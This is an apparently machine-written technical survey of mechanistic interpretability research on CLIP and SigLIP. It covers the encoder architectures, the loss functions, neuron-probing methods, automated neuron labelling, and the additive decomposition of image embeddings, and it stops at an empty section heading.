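# Mechanistic analysis of CLIP: features and circuits in its image and text encoders, and how the two align

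## How CLIP is built and trained

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for captions, that OpenAI released in January 2021. Each network turns its input into a single vector, called an embedding. Training pulls the embedding of an image towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. Images and text therefore share a joint embedding space, and cosine similarity measures how well any image matches any text (1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the networks were trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. The trained networks could sort photographs into categories without having been given labelled examples of them.

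Researchers who analyse CLIP mechanistically want to know how its two networks compute their vectors. They find out what parts of each network respond to, then alter or remove those parts to see how the output changes. CLIP suits this work because it embeds sentences as well as images, so researchers can compare something inside the image network with a description in words. The two networks share no weights, and training compares only their final vectors, so they might either represent the same things in the same way or compute matching outputs in quite different ways.

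### The image encoder

Radford and colleagues trained two kinds of image encoder, vision transformers and ResNets. Most recent analysis concerns the vision transformers. ViT-B/16 is a convenient example, where "B" means base size and "16" means the patches are 16 pixels wide.

The encoder cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds a learned vector for the patch's position. It then puts one more vector in front, the class token, which starts out identical for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch. This gives 197 token positions, each with one running vector.

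Twelve layers follow, and every layer has two steps. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write them, leaving out the normalisation, as

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})$$

where $Z^l$ holds the vectors at all positions after layer $l$. MSA, multi-head self-attention, moves information between positions. It consists of 12 attention heads in this model. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over all positions that sum to one, and adds in a linearly transformed mixture of the vectors it finds there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately: it expands the vector to 3,072 hidden units, applies a non-linear function and maps the result back to 768 numbers.

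The plus signs matter most for analysis. Each attention or MLP step adds to the running vector instead of overwriting it, so researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at the class token equals its starting value plus what the 12 attention steps and 12 MLP steps added there. An analyst can therefore study a head's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the embedding itself, separately from its influence on later layers.

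Layer normalisation complicates the sum a little. It rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread before each step, and the encoder applies it once more to the final state of the class token. A learned matrix then projects that state from 768 numbers to 512, which form the image embedding. The embedding does not use the final states of the 196 patches, so a patch can affect it only if an attention head carries information from the patch to the class token.

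The ResNet version is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and produces at each layer a grid of locations with many channels per location. In the smallest model, RN50, the last grid measures 7 × 7 with 2,048 channels. Radford and colleagues replaced the ResNet's usual averaging over this grid with attention pooling, in which a single attention layer uses the average as its query, weights the locations accordingly and outputs the embedding. This encoder has no class token. It adds each block's output to the block's input but then sets negative values to zero, so its final state is not a plain sum of the blocks' contributions. Gandelsman and colleagues' method relies on the additive structure of the vision transformer, and they restricted it to that design.

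### The text encoder

The tokenizer lowercases a caption and splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of rarer words from a vocabulary of 49,408. It adds a start token and an end-of-text token, and the full sequence has room for 77 tokens. The text encoder then resembles the image encoder. Each token becomes a vector with a position vector added, and 12 layers of attention and MLP write into a residual stream. In the base model, this stream is 512 numbers wide and each layer has 8 attention heads.

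The text encoder has a causal mask, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, whereas any patch in the image encoder can attend to any other. In "a red cube beside a blue sphere", "cube" can attend to "red", but not the reverse. Only the end-of-text token can attend to the whole caption, and its final state is normalised and projected to give the caption embedding. Radford and colleagues kept the mask so that the text encoder could start from a pre-trained language model or be trained with language modelling as a second objective.

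The text encoder is also the smaller of the two, at 63 million parameters against 86 million in the standard ViT-B/16 model, but it may still be larger than necessary. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 combinations of encoder sizes from scratch. With the base image encoder, a text encoder of 18 million parameters averaged 38.1% over 30 tasks, compared with 37.7% for the standard one. They attribute the decline at larger sizes to overfitting in the text encoder. These models saw at most 12 million different image-caption pairs, so the result may not hold for OpenAI's models, which were trained on 400 million.

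### The loss and its temperature

Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. Both encoders run on the whole batch, and every embedding is scaled to length 1, so that the dot product of image embedding $x_i$ and caption embedding $y_j$ is their cosine similarity. With $N$ pairs in the batch, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

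The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The loss is called symmetric because it averages the two directions. The factor $s$ is the logit scale, the inverse of the temperature, and is learned along with the model's other weights. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, which makes $s$ about 14, and capped $s$ at 100 to keep training stable.

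Suppose that an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and of 0.20 and 0.15 with two others. At a logit scale of 100 the three scores are 30, 20 and 15, and the correct caption gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{20}+e^{15}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10}+e^{-15}}\approx 0.99995$$

At the starting temperature, the same three cosines would give it a probability of only about 0.74. The high scale turns a small lead into near certainty. Even a lead of 0.01 between two captions gives odds of $e$ to 1, or roughly 73% against 27%. An analyst who removes a component and sees a cosine move by 0.02 should therefore compare that change with the gap between the competing captions' cosines rather than with the full range from 0 to 1, because a change that small may well have flipped the answer.

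The formula also depends only on differences between the cosines, so adding 0.5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss can therefore be close to zero even when a matching image and caption have a cosine of only 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees. In practice, image and caption embeddings occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap).

A widely accepted flaw in this setup is that the loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for the image, although several of the 32,768 web captions may describe it well. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call this assumption noisy and imperfect but keep it in their own variant of the loss.

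### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can label images without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs the text encoder once on each caption. The image encoder then embeds the image, and the model picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding.

Caption wording affects the result, so evaluators usually write several captions per class and average their embeddings. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) does this and then scales the average back to length 1. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs. The model was a ViT-L/14, which uses 14-pixel patches, running on 336 × 336-pixel images.

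Zero-shot classification always chooses from a given list of captions, so a photo of a lynx can be labeled "cat" if no caption mentions a lynx. Mechanistic studies usually measure an intervention's effect by the change in zero-shot accuracy. But removing a component that carries information about an image can leave accuracy unchanged if that information isn't needed to choose among the captions.

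### The versions researchers study

"CLIP" now refers to a family of models. OpenAI published the weights of its models but not the training data. OpenCLIP is an open-source code base that other groups use to train models of the same architecture on public data, mostly from LAION, a non-profit that collects image-caption pairs from the web. Cherti and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with OpenCLIP models. At size L/14, their model, trained on two billion LAION pairs, nearly equals OpenAI's in ImageNet accuracy (75.2% against 75.5%). But when retrieving MS-COCO images by caption, it places the right image in the top five 71.1% of the time, against 61.1% for OpenAI's. With more compute, ImageNet accuracy improves faster in OpenAI's models, while retrieval improves faster in OpenCLIP's. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data causes these differences, since the architectures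 are identical and control runs with different batch sizes changed the results by only 0.2 to 0.5%.

These measurements describe behaviour and don't show how much the models differ internally. Each model starts from its own random weights, so there is no reason to expect layer 22, head 11 in an OpenCLIP model to do the same job as the head with the same number in OpenAI's. A finding from one checkpoint therefore can't be assumed to hold for another until someone has repeated it there.

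SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, departs further. Zhai and colleagues replaced the competition among captions with a separate yes-or-no question for every image-caption pair in the batch. The model's probability that image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together is

$$\sigma(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

with a learned scale $t$, which starts at 10, and a learned offset $b$, which starts at −10 because nearly all pairs in a batch are mismatches. Their motive was efficiency: on the same four chips a base model fitted a batch of 4,096 under this loss and 2,048 under the old one. For an analyst the change has a side effect. In a finished SigLIP model a given cosine always means the same probability of a match, whatever other captions are around, and in CLIP it does not. The difference disappears in classification, where, as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains, users typically put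 SigLIP's scores through the same competition among classes as CLIP's, and the offset cancels out. The modality gap persists in SigLIP too, according to the same paper.

The readout also changes in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), where the image and text encoders both pool over all positions with an attention layer. Methods that follow the class token or the end-of-text token therefore need rebuilding before they apply. SigLIP 2 also adds training objectives that CLIP lacked, including captioning and masked-patch prediction. The accuracies below come from the paper's comparison and are all for ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels.

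| Family | Training data | Loss | Image embedding read from | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 400 million private pairs | symmetric contrastive | class token (attention pooling in the ResNets) | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP | public sets, mostly LAION | symmetric contrastive | class token | 70.2% |
| SigLIP | WebLI (Google), English pairs | sigmoid per pair | attention pooling | 76.2% |
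| SigLIP 2 | WebLI, 109 languages | sigmoid per pair, plus captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction | attention pooling | 78.2% |

These encoders are still in use. Char and colleagues list image generation, video understanding and segmentation among their current applications. Their most common use may be in language models that accept images. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes the dominant approach as attaching a pre-trained encoder, often CLIP or SigLIP, to a language model through a small connecting network. LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model of this type, uses CLIP's ViT-L at 336 pixels, and the related LLaVA-Video uses SigLIP, as *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) notes.

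Tschannen and colleagues report that their SigLIP 2 encoders work better with language models than the original SigLIP at every model size. Builders can also choose from many other encoders, so findings about OpenAI's or OpenCLIP's models cover only some of those in use. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired each of 70 vision encoders with three language models and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. How well images could be classified from an encoder's output predicted those scores only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.60.

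### Parts, features and interventions

A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLPs, and each neuron has 197 activations per image, one per token position. The equivalent in a ResNet is a channel, which has one activation per location in the grid.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. *Zoom In* identifies features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. If beach photographs scored high along some direction in CLIP's class token and other photographs scored low, that direction would represent the feature "beach".

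Neurons often don't correspond one-to-one with features. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they call such neurons polysemantic. A CLIP neuron that fired for both violins and traffic cones would also be polysemantic. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret, because if two neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible links.

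*Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. In a transformer, researchers can seldom tell what a circuit does from its weights alone, because attention routes information differently for each input, so they also need to intervene on the model. Suppose a handwritten label on an apple makes CLIP answer with the written word. The heads and neurons responsible would count as a circuit for that behaviour if disabling only them restored the answer "apple".

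Mean-ablation, one of the two main interventions, replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps what the component contributes to every image and removes what is specific to the current one. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of all the MLPs in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.25% to 74.12%. The choice of dataset affects what the ablation removes. If the dataset contained only dog photographs, the average would still contain "dog", and the ablation would leave that information in place.

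Activation patching, also called causal tracing, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One could run CLIP on a photograph of a cat, store the output of a single attention head, insert it while the model processes a photograph of a dog, and check whether the embedding moves towards "a photo of a cat". If it does, the head's output is enough to shift the embedding. Ablation may still show that the head is dispensable, because other heads can supply the same information when it is removed. *Where To Look?* (2026) applies activation patching to vision transformers inside vision-language models and lists SigLIP-based encoders as planned work.

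## Finding what excites a single neuron

A neuron's activation is a number, so to learn what the neuron represents, an analyst has to find which inputs raise or lower it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) did this for the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four of OpenAI's ResNet models. It focused on the mid-sized RN50-x4, which has about 2,560 neurons in that layer.

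### Four ways to probe a neuron

The easiest step is to run the encoder over a large collection of images and look at those that activate the neuron most. This can turn up content nobody would have thought to test. But photographs contain many things, and if every top image shows a spider on a web, the ranking doesn't reveal whether the neuron responds to the spider, the web or both.

Feature visualisation helps with that problem. It adjusts the pixels of an artificial image by gradient ascent until the neuron's activation is high, so content that merely accompanies the cause in photographs has no particular reason to appear. CLIP's neurons are awkward subjects, though, because one neuron may respond to a face, a logo and a written name. The optimisation then either blends these into nonsense or shows only one of them. Goh and colleagues' solution, faceted feature visualisation, steers the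 image towards a chosen theme by maximising

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g$ maps the image $x$ to the activations of an earlier layer, and $f$ maps those to the activation of the neuron being studied. The weights $w$ come from a linear classifier trained on the earlier layer to separate images of the theme, such as faces, from ordinary photographs. The symbol $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication, so each entry of $g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))$ estimates how much one earlier unit contributes to the neuron. The second term therefore rewards face-like content only where it also drives the neuron. A simpler term, $w^{\top}g(x)$, would reward any face, and in practice it gave much worse pictures.

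A visualisation of a South African neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which the team then learned was the title of a South African television drama. The method shows only the themes an analyst has collected images for, and the team had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models.

The third step is to render thousands of English words as images, feed them to the image encoder and see which words activate the neuron most. This shows directly whether the neuron responds to writing, and the top words often suggest a name for it. These words can be misleading when the neuron responds to spelling instead of meaning. For example, one neuron detects "-ing", and its activation falls roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to produce "-ing".

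The first three steps cover only the top of the neuron's activation range. For the fourth, the team divided the range from the most negative activation to the most positive into equal intervals and sampled the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The team had to check millions of images to fill the extreme intervals.

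The team labelled more than 400 images for what it calls the East Africa neuron. The strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols, but at medium strength, which is much more common, the images mostly show people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the top images would conclude that the neuron detects national symbols and miss that it responds to ethnicity most of the time. The neuron's name is also doubtful, because the word that excites it most is "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa.

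The fourth step gives the probability of a category at a given activation, but not the probability that the neuron activates when the category is present. Activations cluster around zero, so images the neuron should respond to but doesn't are hard to find among the huge number of unrelated ones. To check the second probability, the team collected images of particular people from a web search and measured the activations for each person. None of the four steps measures how the neuron affects the embedding, which requires separate experiments.

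### What the neurons respond to

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6% unexplained. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% runs from 64% to 88%. They did the blind labelling for only a few neurons, so they judged most of the 76% from strong activations alone.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* uses "multimodal" to refer to different kinds of image. The Spider-Man neuron in RN50-x4 responds to photographs of people in the costume and of spiders, to comic-book drawings, and to the written word "spider". All of these reach the neuron as pixels through the image encoder, without a caption. In InceptionV1, the older classifier studied in *Zoom In*, the nearest equivalent is a general person detector that responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn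 faces or text. Typographic attacks are possible because CLIP neurons respond to writing inside a picture. CLIP also matches image embeddings to caption embeddings, but the researchers found this less interesting because the model is trained directly to do it.

Donald Trump is the only person for whom "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found a neuron in every CLIP model it examined. In a set of about 650 images labelled for the RN50-x4 version, over 90% of those that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to him. The neuron also responds, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produce negative activations, at least four standard deviations below zero in the clearest cases. These values were measured before the step that sets negative activations to zero, so the negative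 responses don't reach the embedding.

An estimated 4% of neurons are regional, meaning they respond to a region's place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and most common faces. Many also respond to the right area of an unlabelled world map. In RN50-x4, 64 neurons, or 2.5%, had five top words that were all explicitly geographic. The team raised the estimate to about 4% to include neurons with indirect words, such as "hockey" for Canada, and says a looser definition would give up to 8%. Every model had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom.

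Some neurons associate a religion or region with crime or violence. One responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Another links illegal immigration to Latin America. To check whether the first association was limited to one neuron, the team compared the whole layer's responses to different written words, after subtracting the average response to 10,000 English words. "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Terrorist", the highest of any word not containing "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98, mostly because both are black text on a white background.

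The polysemantic neurons often respond to things that are alike in one respect. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, perhaps because the words are spelled similarly and the response extended to everything associated with each of them. The team couldn't rule out coincidence.

To test how much a few neurons can do, the team also trained a sparse linear classifier on the layer, using only about three neurons per ImageNet class on average. The right class was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is low for a classifier but high for one that uses so few neurons per class to distinguish a thousand classes. The weights formed a rough hierarchy in which one dog neuron, for example, counted as evidence for huskies, pinschers and spaniels.

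### From image neurons to captions

Zero-shot classification has no trained weights for each class, so the caption embedding has to supply them. Goh and colleagues approximate how it does so. Let $x_i$ hold the activations of all neurons at location $i$ of the last grid, and let $\bar{x}$ be their average over locations. Leaving out constant terms, attention pooling computes

$$A_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\big(W_k x_i\cdot W_q\bar{x}\big),\qquad y=W_o\sum_i A_i W_v x_i = W_oW_v\sum_i A_i x_i$$

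where $y$ is the image embedding. The matrices $W_o$ and $W_v$ are the same at every location and can move outside the sum. Only the attention weights $A_i$ then depend on the image in a non-linear way. If every location held the same vector $x$, the weights would be equal and the sum would simply be $x$. The dot product with a caption embedding $t$ becomes

$$y\cdot t = x^{\top}W\,t,\qquad W=(W_oW_v)^{\top}$$

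This form is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the neurons for a fixed caption and linear in the caption embedding for a fixed image. The vector $Wt$ has one entry per image neuron, and neuron $k$ contributes $x_k(Wt)_k$ to the score before the vectors are scaled to length 1. Real photographs vary from place to place, and the team acknowledges that the approximation is somewhat extreme. It also ignores the possibility that a neuron changes where the pooling layer attends.

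"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines how CLIP represents emotion words, which far outnumber the image encoder's emotion neurons. For "jealous", the text encoder embeds three captions: "i am feeling jealous", "Me feeling jealous on my face" and "a photo of me with a jealous expression on my face". Multiplying each embedding by a matrix $W$ gives a list of weights over the image neurons. The paper repeats this for a list of emotion words and fits a sparse logistic regression to identify the word from the weights. For "jealous", the regression relied on two neurons, one for success and one for grumpy expressions. An image that activates both will score higher with a caption about jealousy, although the sum can't distinguish a grumpy person who has succeeded from one watching someone else succeed.

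"Bored" was a combination of relaxed and grumpy, and "surprised" was a combination of celebration and shock. Some of the components are troubling, such as the neuron for Asian culture that is part of "pressured".

These equations simplify the model. The regression keeps only what distinguishes one emotion word from the others, and the team removed by hand the neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words). In one causal check, they raised the activation of each equation's top neuron while the encoder processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This supports one term of each sum but does not test the combination.

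### The comparison with concept cells

Goh and colleagues compare the CLIP neurons they study with concept cells, neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one person or thing in whatever form it appears. A well-known concept cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, and for her written name. Other concept cells also respond to spoken names, but CLIP's image encoder does not process sound.

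The two kinds of neuron respond to similar things, but this doesn't show that brains and CLIP organise concepts alike. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, looked for evidence of that in brain scans of five people who had viewed 50 images. For each brain region and each model, they measured how much the responses to each pair of images differed, then correlated the brain region's differences with the model's. As a group, models trained on images together with language matched the hippocampus significantly better than vision-only or language-only models did. CLIP's ResNet-50 on its own was not significantly better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

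The brain data are also limited. Across the whole hippocampus, the five people's response patterns did not agree at all, so Choksi and colleagues kept only the 30 most strongly responding voxels (small volumes of tissue, each containing many cells). Only about 5% of recorded hippocampal cells qualify as concept cells, and a scan can't pick them out, so the comparison between individual neurons remains an analogy.

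### How selective the neurons really are

A common objection to all such work is that the top examples make a neuron look more selective than it is. Suppose a neuron's activation exceeds 30 standard deviations on one image in a million and lies between 5 and 30 on one in a thousand. A label based on the extreme images would then describe about 0.1% of the images that clearly activate the neuron.

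Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the objection with human participants. They showed people nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely do, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Their nine models included a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP ViT-B, both from OpenCLIP, with 84 neurons from each. When the two new images came from opposite extremes of the neuron's activation range, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

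Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for the CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50 by drawing the new images from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the extreme. Performance dropped sharply, and it fell nearly to chance when feature visualisations replaced photographs. A neuron that was easy to understand at the extremes was not reliably easy to understand below them. The test would be unfair if the moderate images reflected a separate behaviour of the neuron, but they consider this unlikely because the activations tapered off smoothly with no second peak. The East Africa neuron suggests that the distribution can be smooth even when the content changes, in which case the reference images were still a poor guide to what the neuron responds to at moderate activations.

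In the same experiment, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones in both CLIP models, though not in most of the others. Goh and colleagues studied only the last layer, so the 76% figure is probably too high for the rest of the network. However, the experiment used ordinary feature visualisations, and faceted ones might have helped people more.

### Automated labelling

Labelling by hand doesn't scale to thousands of neurons, and CLIP itself has become a tool for automating it. In Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), the analyst embeds a set of images and a list of words, such as the 20,000 commonest in English, and computes how well CLIP matches each image to each word. The program then picks the word whose matches best fit the neuron's activations. Its preferred score is roughly

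$$\log p(\text{word}\mid\text{top images})-\lambda\log p(\text{word})$$

where the second term penalises words that would fit any neuron. On the output layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the right label is known to be the class name, the method chose it for 95% of neurons when given the class names as its list. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good match in 65.5% of cases. It labels five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes.

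In practice the score uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most, so the objection about top examples applies here too. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that it will miss neurons with different functions at different activation levels. Using it on CLIP's own neurons would also be circular, because the labelling model could contain the same associations as the neuron, such as the one between Islam and terrorism.

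Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated the experiments in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Their program, MAIA, uses the vision-language model GPT-4V to write code for studying a neuron. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most strongly, generate new images, and edit existing ones, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt to see whether the activation drops. Such edits can show whether the neuron responds to the bow tie itself or to something that usually appears with it, which ranking photographs cannot do.

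The team tried MAIA on 100 neurons from CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder and on 100 from each of two other networks. They scored each label by whether images generated to match it activated the neuron more than unrelated images did. MAIA beat MILAN, an earlier captioning method, on all three networks and often did as well as human experts using the same tools. On artificial neurons with known functions, judges preferred MAIA's labels to the experts' 53% of the time. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs supervision, because it tends to confirm its first hypothesis, draws conclusions from small samples and depends on image editors that sometimes fail to make the requested edits.

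Recent papers still use MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts its tools to newer language models and lets the agent reuse variables from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) labels neurons and sparse autoencoder features with a compact version that runs on local models and stops after 25 rounds. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same approach to neurons in the monkey visual system, testing hypotheses on a computer model of the cells.

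A simpler loop may label neurons about as well as a full agent. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to propose a concept, generates five images of it and measures the neuron's average activation. The language model then uses the result to propose a better concept, and the loop runs ten times. On average, a quarter of the resulting labels were concepts missing from the predefined vocabulary. The benchmark measures how reliably images of the labelled concept activate the neuron more than control images do, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. LINE scored 0.94 on an ImageNet ViT-B/16, against 0.74 for CLIP-Dissect. The comparison favours LINE because the benchmark also uses generated images. None of the networks tested was a CLIP model.

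Zaigrajew and colleagues also report the correlation, over a whole set of images, between each neuron's activation and SigLIP's score for how well the image matches the neuron's label. For LINE's labels, the correlation was only about 0.03 on the same ViT-B/16 and about 0.08 on a ResNet-50. Noise in SigLIP's scores for unrelated images lowers these numbers. Even so, a label can pass the benchmark easily and still predict very little about the neuron's activation on an ordinary photograph.

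## Splitting an image embedding into contributions from layers, heads and patches

The images that activate a neuron most suggest what it responds to, but they don't show how much it changes the embedding. A vision transformer builds the embedding by addition, so an analyst can work backwards from it. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote the image embedding as a sum of thousands of vectors, each from a known part of the encoder, and compared those vectors with captions.

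### Deriving the sum

The projection $P$ into the joint embedding space is linear, so it can act separately on the class token's starting value and on everything the layers added to it:

$$M(I)=P\,[Z^0]_{cls}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l)]_{cls}$$

Here $M(I)$ is the embedding of image $I$, $L$ is the number of layers, and "cls" picks out the class token's position.

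The attention terms split further. Each head adds a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, so

$$[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

The weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention from the class token to position $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at that position. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ determines what the head copies. Each $c_{i,l,h}$ is a vector in the joint embedding space. ViT-B/16 has one for each layer, head and position, or 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 per image. Summing them over positions gives the contribution of one head, and summing them over layers and heads gives the contribution of one position.

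These equations leave out layer normalisation. The normalisation at the input of each attention or MLP step causes no trouble, because the sum only concerns what the steps output. The final one, applied to the class token just before $P$, has to go into the sum. For a vector $x$ whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\odot x-\left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta\right)$$

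with learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and a tiny constant $\epsilon$. Gandelsman and colleagues record $\mu$ and $\sigma$ while the encoder processes the image. They fold the factor in front of $x$ into $P$ and divide the bracket equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$. Every position gets the same share, so this choice can't change the pattern of a heatmap. The sum is exact for the unaltered image. Removing a large term would in reality also change $\sigma$ and so rescale all the others, and the calculation ignores this because it holds $\sigma$ fixed.

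### A worked example

Suppose an image embedding has only two dimensions and is the sum of three terms, and we are choosing between two captions for the image. Each cell in the last two columns is the dot product of that row's term with that column's caption embedding.

| Term | Vector | "a photo of a dog" (0.6, 0.8) | "a photo of a cat" (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
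| Head B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| MLP | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Sum | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The columns add up exactly, since (3, 2) has a dot product of 3.4 with the dog caption and 3.6 with the cat caption. Dividing both by the length of the image vector, about 3.61, gives cosine similarities of 0.94 and 1.00. The divisor is the same for both captions, so the cat caption scores higher either way. However, a term's dot product is not its share of the cosine, because removing the term also changes the length of the image vector.

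Both heads favour the dog, and the MLP tips the answer to the cat.

### Which layers write to the embedding

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by mean-ablating them, replacing them with their averages over the ImageNet validation set. They used three OpenCLIP models trained on two billion LAION pairs. They replaced the terms only in the final sum, so later layers still received each component's real output. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. "Class token to itself" refers to the terms with $i=0$, where a head copies from the class token back to itself.

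| Model | Unaltered | MLPs ablated | Class token to itself ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

The paper describes the MLPs' direct effect as negligible, which is fair for the two larger models, but ViT-B/16 loses 3.2 points, nearly three times as much as ViT-L/14.

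For the attention layers, they ablated the direct effects of every layer from the first up to a cut-off, which they gradually raised. Accuracy hardly changed until the cut-off reached the last four layers, then fell steeply. These four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads in ViT-L/14, but they make up a third of the layers in ViT-B/16, so the effect is less concentrated there.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, ablated layers starting from the last in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and five other vision transformers. Accuracy fell quickly to zero in CLIP and in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were gone. The architecture therefore doesn't force a model to rely on its late layers. Balasubramanian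 and colleagues think the ImageNet models store the features they need for ImageNet classes redundantly across layers.

The decomposition also extends to part of the ResNet version of CLIP. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) writes the output of the attention pooling layer as a sum over its heads and positions, but does not decompose the convolutional layers below it.

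### What mean-ablation cannot detect

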